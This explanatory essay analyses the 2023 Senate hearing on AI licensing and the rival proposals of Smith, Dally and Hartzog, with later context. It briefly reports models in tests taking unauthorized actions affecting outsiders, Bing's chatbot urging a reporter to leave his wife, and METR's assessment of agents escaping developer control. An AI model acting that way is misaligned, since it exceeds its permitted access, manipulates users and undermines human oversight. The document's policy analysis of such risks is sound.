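# The September 2023 Senate hearing on AI licensing: Brad Smith, William Dally and Woodrow Hartzog

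## How AI licensing came before the Senate in 2023

On September 12, 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on a proposal to make companies obtain a federal license for powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal came from the subcommittee's two leading members, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, its Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Four days earlier they had announced a one-page outline of a national AI law, with licensing at the top. The witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. All three accepted licensing in some form but disagreed over which systems should need a license, what danger licensing should guard against, and how much other law the country would need.

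A few terms recur in the debate. An AI model is a program that has learned its behavior from data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time; in 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer is a company that builds a model, and a deployer is a company that uses one in a product or service, such as a bank that screens mortgage applications with another company's model. Some companies, including Microsoft, are both.

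### What a license does

A license is government permission that a person or company must get before doing something. Smith compared it with a driver's license. Under the scheme he favored, no company could offer a covered model "until you pass through that gate" (hearing transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Licensing, unlike the other tools lawmakers were considering, makes a company wait for approval before it acts. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A company that registers tells the government what it has built and then carries on. An auditor compares a system or a company with some standard, and other rules determine what happens after a bad audit. Liability comes later still, once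 somebody has suffered harm and goes to court. All of these let a company act while the government is still gathering information, whereas licensing requires the company to supply the evidence first. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) calls licensing and prohibition "essentially two sides of the same coin", because a licensed activity is unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise.

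As *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains, licenses also differ from mandatory standards, which govern how a company carries out an activity. A license determines who may carry it out at all, and it includes a way to take a product off the market if the holder stops meeting the conditions. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls such schemes approval regulation and cites the Blumenthal–Hawley framework as a proposal for one.

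*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop it. A deployment license is closer to the way governments treat other risky activities. The case for a development license is that a deployment license would come too late if a thief stole the model or an employee leaked it before release. It would also come too late to cover developers' internal use of the model and trials with paid testers, which often begin well before the public sees it.

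Licensing is a demanding form of regulation because somebody must decide what counts as passing. According to *AI Model Registries*, it suits mature industries, where regulators already know which precautions reduce the risk, but in 2024 the methods for evaluating the safety of AI models were still immature. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on work by Guha and colleagues, adds that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency and criteria for judging models before sale. Setting these up would take months or years, and the burden might fall hardest on small developers and leave the market to a few rich ones. Licensing also raises a constitutional difficulty. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) find that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, though not enough to rule out regulation.

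### The May hearing and Microsoft's blueprint

Licensing came up on May 16, 2023, at the subcommittee's first hearing on AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from a commission. Altman agreed that an agency should issue licenses to AI companies and be able to take them away.

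When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, a set of tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts. One test he suggested was whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a license. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for what might come later, as companies moved toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Certified Safe* quotes similar Senate testimony from someone outside the industry, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND.

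Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under what she called precision regulation, the riskiest uses would face the strictest rules. Existing agencies would enforce them, and she saw no need for a new one. When Graham pressed her on whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes". Hirono saw a weakness in regulating by use, since the same tool that writes a joke can also write material for election fraud. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI companies, would have gone further than IBM, with a system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to argue that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, outside scientists would check the argument, and an agency would monitor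 the product after release, with the power to recall it.

Nine days later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call. *Governing AI* (2023), a Microsoft policy paper with a foreword by Smith, divided AI technology into layers and proposed different law for each. Applications are the top layer, and Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough for them. For example, a bank may not discriminate in its lending, whether or not it uses AI. The most capable models are the next layer and would need a license from a new agency. The bottom layer is the data centers that train and run those models, and their operators would need licenses too.

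To get a model license, a developer would give notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have both its own staff and outsiders test it before release. Monitoring would continue after release. The data-center license was mainly a means of enforcement, since the most capable models depended on huge amounts of computing power and specialized chips. Microsoft drew here on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious activity.

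Microsoft admitted that it could not yet say which models the rule should cover. The amount of computing used in training is easy to work with, but it only approximates a model's abilities, and it becomes a worse measure as developers learn to build capable models with less computing. A threshold based on abilities would last longer but be much harder to define. The company proposed starting with a computing threshold and moving to one based on abilities "in short order".

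Microsoft had a large financial stake in how AI would be regulated. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) put the company's investment in OpenAI at $10 billion. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. Models Need Government Regulation*, reported fears of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain. Big companies might use license rules to shut out competitors. Makers of open-weight models were the most exposed because anyone can download and run their models' trained parameters, so they could hardly promise to know their customers. Google, Kahn noted, did not go as far as asking for a new agency and preferred to rely on existing regulators. These concerns don't prove that Microsoft's proposal was a bad one,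 and the company would have had to apply for licenses itself, but they are a reason to look closely at where the licensing threshold falls and who sets it.

### Voluntary commitments and the July hearing

The White House took a quicker route. On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. They also agreed to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The companies did not need officials to approve the test results or permit a release.

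Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" when he opened the subcommittee's second hearing four days later, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). He had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He listed standards on which he saw the parties converging, starting with a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development".

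Two of that day's witnesses supported licenses outright. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, wanted them for people and organizations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted them together with a duty to recall systems that break the rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did not use the word in his opening statement. He asked that new models pass a battery of safety tests before release, which would work much like licensing if a regulator could block models that failed. But he also said that the science of testing was in its infancy. Developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviors without releasing it widely, which creates the risk, and a licensing agency would face the same problem from the start.

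Amodei worried most that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. Guha and colleagues later doubted that rules for language models were the right response. They found pointers on Wikipedia much like those that chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more. Their finding about 2023 chatbots is weak evidence about later models, but their argument that rules should match the harm does not depend on it.

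Hawley emphasized the courts, telling the hearing that rights on paper mean nothing if people cannot sue to enforce them. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many suits over what their users post.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, reported that the senators announced their framework on September 8 and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The page Blumenthal's office published has five parts, four of which could work without a licensing requirement.

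- **Legal accountability.** Companies would be liable when their AI breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes other harm that the law recognizes. Both the new oversight body and the injured could bring cases, and Section 230 would not apply. Congress would also act directly against sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference.
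- **National security.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with AI. Providers would watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.
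- **Consumers and children.** Companies that deploy AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to install "safety brakes". People would get control over their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

The senators' "safety brakes" include notice that AI is making a decision about someone, and a right to human review. Microsoft's blueprint uses the phrase for a built-in way to detect unintended behavior in a system that runs, say, an electricity grid, and to disengage that system. The notice and review that someone refused a loan needs would not make a grid safer.

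The licensing part covers developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators combined OpenAI's idea of licensing models based on how powerful they are with some of IBM's concern about how models are used. An applicant would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance (control of the data that goes into a model) and adverse incident reporting. An independent body would run the scheme and could audit companies seeking licenses. It would work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with powers of their own, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture.

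Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework has some serious gaps, though no statute would fit on one page and Blumenthal told the September hearing that they had "no pride of authorship" and welcomed criticism. The first sentence under the heading on a licensing regime calls only for companies to "register". But the next sentence makes registration one of the requirements for a license, and another clause covers auditing companies that seek licenses, so a real license is the better reading. The senators did not write, however, that a company needs a license to train, release or run a model, or that the oversight body could refuse or revoke one. Without such a rule, the framework would create only a register with audits.

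The senators also set no capability threshold, either as an amount of computing or as a list of dangerous abilities, the two measures Microsoft had weighed in May. Only the word "sophisticated" and the example of GPT-4 indicated which models were covered, and the example was bound to become outdated. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover more and more ordinary models as the technology spread, but if it rose with the frontier, older models would drop out of the scheme without having become any safer.

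The license conditions concern a company's procedures. A developer must have a testing program, but the senators did not say whether it could release a model that did badly in the tests, whereas Altman and Amodei had both asked for tests that a model must pass. The senators also did not say when a developer would need the license. Pre-deployment testing suggests that it would be needed before release, but the duty to register falls on companies "developing" models, which might mean before training. The treatment of facial recognition is also odd, because much of the danger depends on who uses it and for what, yet the licensing part puts the duty on the developer and none on the deployer. The proposal does not mention open-weight models.

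### The witnesses and their employers

Three people testified on those terms on September 12. *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the announcement from Senator Blumenthal's office, described the hearing as the subcommittee's third on AI. Smith spoke for Microsoft, which would have needed licenses as a developer and perhaps as an operator of data centers, and which stood to gain if the cost of getting one kept smaller rivals away. Dally spoke for Nvidia. By his count, more than 40,000 companies used its platforms, so it had an interest in there being many AI developers and in how far the framework's export controls on hardware would reach. Hartzog taught law at Boston University and was a fellow of the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis, and neither university relied on AI models or chips for its income. Microsoft had signed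 the White House commitments in July, and Dally told the senators that Nvidia was endorsing them that day.

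## What each witness would have licensed

The senators' one-page outline left open who would need a license and for what, and the three witnesses gave different answers. Brad Smith wanted to license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. William Dally wanted to license risky services, whatever model they used. Woodrow Hartzog wanted a company to prove itself trustworthy before it could enter the market.

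### Smith: models and data centers

In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith kept the three layers of Microsoft's May blueprint: applications, models and cloud infrastructure. He saw no need for new law on most models, which do one job, such as translating text. He wanted licenses for a small class of highly capable models because developers cannot fully predict what these models will do. Often a developer learns the limits of such a model's abilities only by letting people use it, for example in a controlled release. Smith thought the risks of these models were too large and too little understood to leave to self-regulation.

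Most of Smith's conditions for a model license were in the blueprint, including notice of large training runs and testing before release. He added that developers should share important safety findings with the regulator. The regulator might also restrict how a company releases a model, depending on how well users and authorities could handle the remaining risk.

Data-center operators would need a separate license, with standards for cybersecurity and physical security. They would also have to know their customers, at least for sensitive uses. Blumenthal's example was that a company renting out a supercomputer should make sure the customer isn't the Chinese army. Smith also wanted developers to "know the cloud", meaning they could run highly capable models only in licensed data centers. A developer with a licensed model therefore couldn't move it to a cheaper, unlicensed operator. A third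 duty, to "know the content", would require deployers to label AI-made images and video where there was a serious risk of deception.

Smith was less clear about applications. In writing, he wanted regulators to enforce existing laws, and his detailed design had no license for applications. At the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that certain applications with the highest risk would need a license too. He repeated this to GeekWire afterward, describing applications with the most power and the most effect on people's rights. But he did not want a single agency to approve everything. The Food and Drug Administration would keep approving drugs and would have to learn to assess AI.

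Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wanted answers precise enough to write into a statute, so he asked whether a company would need the license to train a model, to sell access to it, or to buy and use it. Smith said it should mostly be "a license to deploy", perhaps with a duty to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. Ossoff found "deploy" ambiguous and asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before anybody could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. His license to deploy would therefore fall mainly on developers rather than on the companies usually called deployers in this debate.

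Smith compared AI licensing with aircraft certification. Before Boeing can sell a new plane to United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that it is safe, and a future model, which he called "GPT-12", would go through something similar. He also saw aviation as a model for international rules, because common standards let a plane fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. He hoped that an AI system judged safe in one country could likewise qualify in another.

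The airliner comparison shows clearly where the license would apply, but it makes the regulator's job look easier than it would be. Engineers know what an airliner is for and what must not fail, but a frontier model may have faults that developers cannot easily find before wide release, as Amodei had warned in July. Monitoring after release would catch some of the faults that tests missed.

### Dally: services

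Dally (2023) noted that driving, flying, medicine, banking, engineering and legal services can all do serious harm and already require licenses. AI-enabled services in high-risk sectors, he wrote, "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". A medical chatbot would have to satisfy the FDA like any other medical tool. Lower-risk uses might need lighter licensing or some other regulation, and the thousands of startups working on AI models should face the same rules as any other business.

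In his opening statement at the hearing, Dally said only that such services "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary", where his written statement had said "should". With "when necessary", he also left others to decide when the requirements would apply. But "enhanced" suggests something stricter than existing rules, and the opening statement was a shortened version of the written one. When Ossoff questioned him later, Dally said plainly that the country needs to regulate whatever has "high consequences if the model goes awry". The written sentence is probably the better guide to his view, though he never committed to a particular new license.

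He also did not say who would hold the license. His list mixes licenses for people, such as drivers and lawyers, with licenses for firms, such as banks. If an AI system gives legal advice, its developer might need a license, or the license of the lawyer who uses the system might be enough.

Smith and Dally differed more over frontier models. Dally used the term only for gigantic future models far beyond the ChatGPT of 2023. He warned that they might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities" and said nobody should release them before they were safe. Smith wanted a license for a similar reason, but Dally proposed none for the models themselves and called the White House's voluntary commitments "a solid start".

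### Hartzog: companies

Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, gave licensing only a few sentences. He saw it as a way to make institutions prove that they deserve trust "as a prerequisite to market entry". A company would need a sound basis for processing people's data and for deploying its technology. This would end the arrangement in which the public bears the risk until someone shows that a system has done harm.

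Hartzog regarded procedural checks on their own as half measures, so he would make the license one part of a much larger body of law. Companies would owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people who depend on their systems, backed by strong liability rules. He would ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing.

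Hartzog argued that the law should regulate a technology itself as well as its uses, because design makes some things easier to do. Facial recognition, he said, gives power to whoever is watching. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether Congress should focus on the design of generative AI or on its outputs, he said both. He disagreed with Dally, who would have based regulation almost entirely on how a technology is used.

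Hartzog's standard is hard to apply as written. He wanted companies to justify their systems "by proving they will not harm us", which the maker of a kitchen knife could not do. A workable statute would have to specify which harms count and how much evidence is enough. He also didn't specify a company size or level of risk at which a license would be required, so the requirement might cover a two-person startup as well as OpenAI.

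### One model under three designs

A hypothetical case shows how far apart the designs are. Suppose a developer trains a highly capable general-purpose model in a rented data center. A health company uses the model to build an adviser that recommends treatments to patients. A software firm uses the same model to rate job applicants' emotions from video interviews and sells the ratings to employers.

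Under Smith's design, the developer notifies the authorities of the training run, tests the model and applies for a license. Until it gets one, neither of its customers can use the model. The data center needs its own license. The adviser must then satisfy the FDA, and the emotion product must comply with employment law. Going by Smith's remarks at the hearing, either product might need a license as well, but nothing in his design forbids rating people's emotions. If the model were just below the threshold for "highly capable", the developer would need no license, although the two products might do just as much damage.

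Under Dally's design, the developer and the data center need no license, but the health company needs approval for its adviser. The emotion product must comply with laws against discrimination, but hiring is not among the licensed activities Dally listed, so the software firm might well need no license. The design runs into a problem when a patient asks the developer's own chatbot the same question instead of asking the adviser. If that makes the chatbot a medical service, nearly every general-purpose chatbot needs medical approval, and perhaps banking and legal licenses too. Otherwise, patients can get much the same advice from a product that no medical regulator has approved.

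Hartzog would ban the emotion product. Making it more accurate would not change that, because he considers accurate systems, if anything, more dangerous in the hands of the powerful. The health company would have to justify its adviser before selling it, and a duty of loyalty would stop the company from favoring drugs whose makers paid it. The developer would have to qualify too, and might be liable for giving the software firm the means to do harm. But it seems hard for a developer to justify in advance a model whose uses other companies have yet to invent.

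All three designs put a check on the medical adviser. Only Smith's clearly requires government approval of the model itself, and only Hartzog's forbids the emotion product. None of the designs rules out the others, so a single law could combine all three, but the health company would then have to wait for two approvals, one for the model and one for its adviser.

### Where to draw the line

Ossoff asked Smith whether a law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, but such models were expensive to create, and there might be only one, two or ten of them to regulate. He then described a hypothetical academic who uses fewer chips and less data to build an open-source model that does just four things well. Somebody, he said, might use that model to create a virus that spreads around the world.

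Smith called this a conundrum, and it is a serious problem for the computing threshold that Microsoft had proposed as a starting point in May. A small, specialized model could fall far below the threshold and still be dangerous. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would cover it, but somebody would first have to test the model, and many small developers might then have to test theirs. Smith didn't want that either, and told GeekWire that a system open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards". His partial remedy was to build safety controls into data centers so that open models could run there without doing such harm, but a person who wanted to make a virus would presumably run the model somewhere else.

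Dally, asked the same question, compared a model that determines a medical procedure with one that controls a building's temperature. A mistake by the first could kill a patient, while a mistake by the second wastes some power. This is a sensible way to rank accidents, but it doesn't cover Smith's virus example. A model that helps somebody make a virus has done what its user asked, so it hasn't gone awry in Dally's sense, and the user is unlikely to apply for a license.

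### Copies that nobody can recall

Ossoff then asked how any licensing law could work when somebody might load a dangerous model onto a device that isn't online. Dally agreed that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a big USB drive, and added that people could train models in a data center anywhere in the world. He concluded that governments can effectively regulate only the use and deployment of models, and said developers would go elsewhere if the United States made it too hard to create them.

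Hartzog accepted that governments could not know everything. He worried that trying to track every copy would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale and still fail. Smith was more hopeful because banks had worked under "know your customer" rules for 30 years, and he thought the rules had done a lot of good even though criminals still moved money. He expected like-minded governments to cooperate before any global system emerged.

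Models have grown since 2023, but Dally's point about the USB drive still holds. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the Chinese company's model has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a portable drive that holds 3 terabytes. Running it is harder, because a user would need at least 15 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, working together. Smith's licensed data centers would therefore still give a government some control over models of this size, but the academic's small model might run on a desktop computer.

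Copying also weakens the comparison with aircraft. Blumenthal mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX, which had to be redesigned after it crashed, and said airlines around the world had looked to the United States to approve the new version. Regulators could ground those planes during the redesign. They cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the decision to allow an open-weight model's release is practically final.

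### Does anyone control a chokepoint?

Blumenthal compared AI with nuclear technology, where export controls limit the sale of a few "chokepoint" technologies that a weapons program needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Dally, whose employer, Nvidia, earned its money by selling AI chips, replied that AI has no chokepoint. He said that other companies in America, Asia and Europe made chips that could do AI, and that buyers who could not get Nvidia's would "get them somewhere else". Programmers would then write their software for the rival chips, he argued, and the United States would lose its lead.

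Smith answered directly on moral grounds. He did not want to look back after retirement and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it otherwise. He thought companies and countries should both turn down some sales. Earlier he had also argued that control was practical. Because American companies led in chips, cloud services and frontier models, the government could allow chip exports only to trusted data centers that checked their customers. Hartzog agreed with Smith and said that if a technology is that dangerous, lawmakers should ask again whether it ought to exist. "We don't win the race to violate human rights", he said. Neither man disputed that foreign buyers had other suppliers.

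By 2026 many Chinese buyers had turned to those suppliers. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported the research firm IDC's figures for the two companies' shares of China's data-center market in the first half of the year. According to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Chinese chips made up more than half of the market by July, but Nvidia's chips still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

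Market share in one country is a poor measure of how much computing power the alternatives can supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an Epoch AI analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. They expect Huawei to improve considerably by 2030 but probably not to catch up, since export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding. Nvidia's supply chain also has a bottleneck, in Taiwan. When Hawley asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the company, Dally answered in *Questions for the Record* that it would need other sources for "a wide range of components and services" if its suppliers there were disrupted. Dally was right that buyers would look elsewhere, but they could not get nearly as much computing power, and controls on a supplier's sales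 can slow others down even if the supplier doesn't have a complete monopoly.

The record on finished models is better for Dally. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each of the best open-weight models of December 3, 2026 with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

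*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the fairer measure, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

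On these figures, if an American agency refused to license a closed model, people could download one of similar general ability within about three to ten months. The model at the short end of that range is Chinese, and its developer would not need American permission to publish it at home. General scores do not measure whether a model can help make a virus, so the delay for a particular danger could be shorter or longer. A delay of a few months is much shorter than Blumenthal's nuclear comparison suggests, but it could still give software companies time to fix weaknesses the stronger model had found.

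## The disputes over loss of control and half measures

The witnesses wanted to license different things partly because their fears differed. Smith wanted laws to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Dally thought this could not happen. Hartzog worried more about systems that do exactly what their owners want, and he expected most of the rules proposed in 2023 to do little about them.

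### Dally's argument that people will stay in control

In *Testimony of Bill Dally*, Dally (2023) claimed that AI is a software program, "not a nuclear reactor". He said its developers choose its tasks and train it for them, and it can do nothing else. Because it can affect only what people connect its outputs to, he argued, people will always decide how much power it has. A program trained to answer questions, for example, might explain how to fly a plane but could not take one over. He concluded that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality".

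Just before this, Dally had warned that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect. He also conceded that people may not be able to predict everything a model will do. Such a model can do more than its developers meant to train it to do. His argument therefore has to rest on the claim that a surprising ability does no harm as long as nobody connects the model to anything dangerous.

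Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true" and asked how to prevent it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Dally first corrected him, saying that only general intelligence that gets out of control was science fiction and that autonomous AI was already in use in self-driving vehicles. He said he would keep a human in the loop for any critical application, meaning that a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. This, he said, would keep AI from shutting down the power grid or making planes fall out of the sky.

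Dally's own example is a problem for this answer, because a self-driving car can kill somebody and cannot wait for a person to approve each turn of the wheel. If a person's decision to put the car on the road is enough to count as human control, then almost every system is under human control, because somebody chose to switch it on. Dally also wrote that people can keep a human in the loop "for any activity we wish", which leaves open whether they will choose to. A company might well drop the human approver if a rival's product worked faster without one, and Dally did not ask Congress to require one.

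### What AI agents have done since

In 2023 most people knew AI as a chatbot that wrote text. Companies have since built agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other tools. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside AI companies might escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment.

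The claim that AI does only what developers train it to do was already doubtful at the time of the hearing. General-purpose language models learn mostly by predicting text, and nobody lists in advance everything they will learn to do. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife, which Microsoft had not intended.

Dally's point about connections has held up better, though only in a literal sense. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) report that models under test took unauthorized actions that affected outsiders, in some cases after people had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models reached only what they were connected to, as Dally said they would, but where the internet connection was a mistake, nobody had decided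 to give them that access. People can control an AI system through its connections only if they know what those connections are, and a system with internet access has a great many.

Dally's conclusion has some support from METR. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and covered one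 internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but they say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

METR and Dally had different reasons for thinking the risk low. Dally expected people to stay in control however capable the models became, because people would still choose what to connect them to. If models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless safeguards improve too.

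### Smith's safety brakes

Smith shared Dally's aim of keeping people in control but wanted the law to require it. He told the senators that safety brakes would help ensure that the threats people worried about "remain part of science fiction". Smith took the idea from elevators. Elisha Otis invented a brake that catches the car if the cables fail, and cities soon required one in every elevator. Smith proposed four rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or traffic systems:

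1. Regulators would define which systems need a brake. They might start with highly capable systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, work at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm if they failed.
2. Developers would have to build in the means to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage the system.
3. Deployers would have to test and monitor the system, and prove that they can operate the brake.
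4. The system could run only in a licensed data center, whose operator would provide another brake in case the others failed.

Brakes suit fast systems better than Dally's human in the loop, because a person has to step in only when something goes wrong. But an elevator is an easy case, since its brake responds to one simple fault and a stopped elevator is safe. A brake on an AI system has to detect unintended behavior in a program whose developers may not know everything it can do. Disengaging a system that runs a power grid could cause a blackout unless people are ready to take over at once.

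Smith's starting list also leaves out most of the agents that concerned METR. An agent that writes software inside an AI company does not handle physical inputs and outputs, so it would not be required to have a brake, whatever harm it might do. Smith admitted in 2023 that few systems yet had the control over infrastructure he described, and he presented the brakes as rules for the future. Regulators could extend the rules to agents, but they would have to define quite differently which systems need brakes.

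### Hartzog's four half measures

Hartzog spoke about the power that AI gives to the companies and governments that use it, and said nothing about runaway AI. He called four popular remedies half measures because he thought they would leave that power largely intact.

Transparency lets people see a system without giving them any means to change it. Someone who learns that an algorithm turned down her loan may still have no way to fight the decision. Companies can also work to remove bias, but people disagree about what fairness is, and a system that treats all groups equally well can still be used to manipulate all of them. A company can adopt ethical principles that renounce practices it never engaged in, and keep quiet about the dubious ones that make money. When individuals are given control over their data, companies design the choices, and people click "I agree" because they have little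 alternative. Hartzog wants the law to protect people regardless of what they click.

Hartzog's main example was facial recognition. Lawmakers and companies first welcomed it on the usual conditions of transparency, ethical principles, less bias and consent. Meanwhile, companies large and small scraped photographs of people from the web on the pretext that they were public. Hawley told Smith that Microsoft had released MS-Celeb, a database of 10 million faces, in 2016 without the consent of the people in it, and had taken three years to withdraw it. Smith said Microsoft adopted its six ethical principles for AI in 2018, so by Hawley's dates the database was still available after that. Hawley also said that China had used the database to train its facial recognition. Smith said he was not familiar with that and attributed China's lead in the technology to the large amount of data it had at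 home.

Hartzog's remedies come mostly from older law. He would hold developers liable for defective design, as the makers of other products are, and for giving others the means to deceive or mistreat people. American law has placed the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality he proposed on the stronger party in unequal relationships for hundreds of years. His call for bans rested on a further idea. In *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, a short article after the hearing, he said that the most important thing was to resist the idea that AI is inevitable, since lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all.

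A ban spares regulators from testing each product, but it also rules out the technology's good uses. Hartzog accepted that there was room for debate even about face surveillance, which he considers too dangerous ever to be safe.

### Senator Hirono's objection

In his opening statement, Smith approvingly quoted the criticism of "half measures" and urged the senators to go ahead with their framework. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she was not sure what the phrase meant. She said that anybody could use AI for anything and that other regulatory schemes already covered many of those activities. Smith replied that somebody would have to define a full measure and a half measure, but that "we can all agree that half measures are not good enough".

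Hartzog gave his definition later, when Blumenthal asked about deepfakes in elections. He said a half measure is necessary but not sufficient, risks giving the illusion that lawmakers have done enough, and "doesn't really disrupt the business model and the financial incentives" behind the problem. He rightly called this last part the pivotal point. Almost any rule is necessary but not sufficient, and nobody calls seat belts a half measure for that reason. Whether a rule creates an illusion depends on who is looking at it. The effect on incentives can be tested by comparing what a company would earn from a harmful practice before and after the rule.

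### Hawley, Smith and the Bing chatbot

Hawley pressed Smith on why parents should trust Microsoft with their children. Children could use Bing Chat from the age of 13, and Hawley doubted that Microsoft had any reliable way to check their ages. He asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the minimum age and verifying users' ages, and later named 18. Smith declined because he did not want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra. He had seen plans in South Korea for digital textbooks with an AI tutor.

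Hawley answered by citing the *New York Times* reporter whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife, and asked what it might say to a child if it said that to an adult. Smith said that the product had reached only 20,000 people at the time, that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break it, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. "We didn't envision that use", he said. He also said that Microsoft uses a program called a classifier to spot dangerous questions, such as how to commit suicide, and that further instructions make the chatbot refuse to answer or point the user to help.

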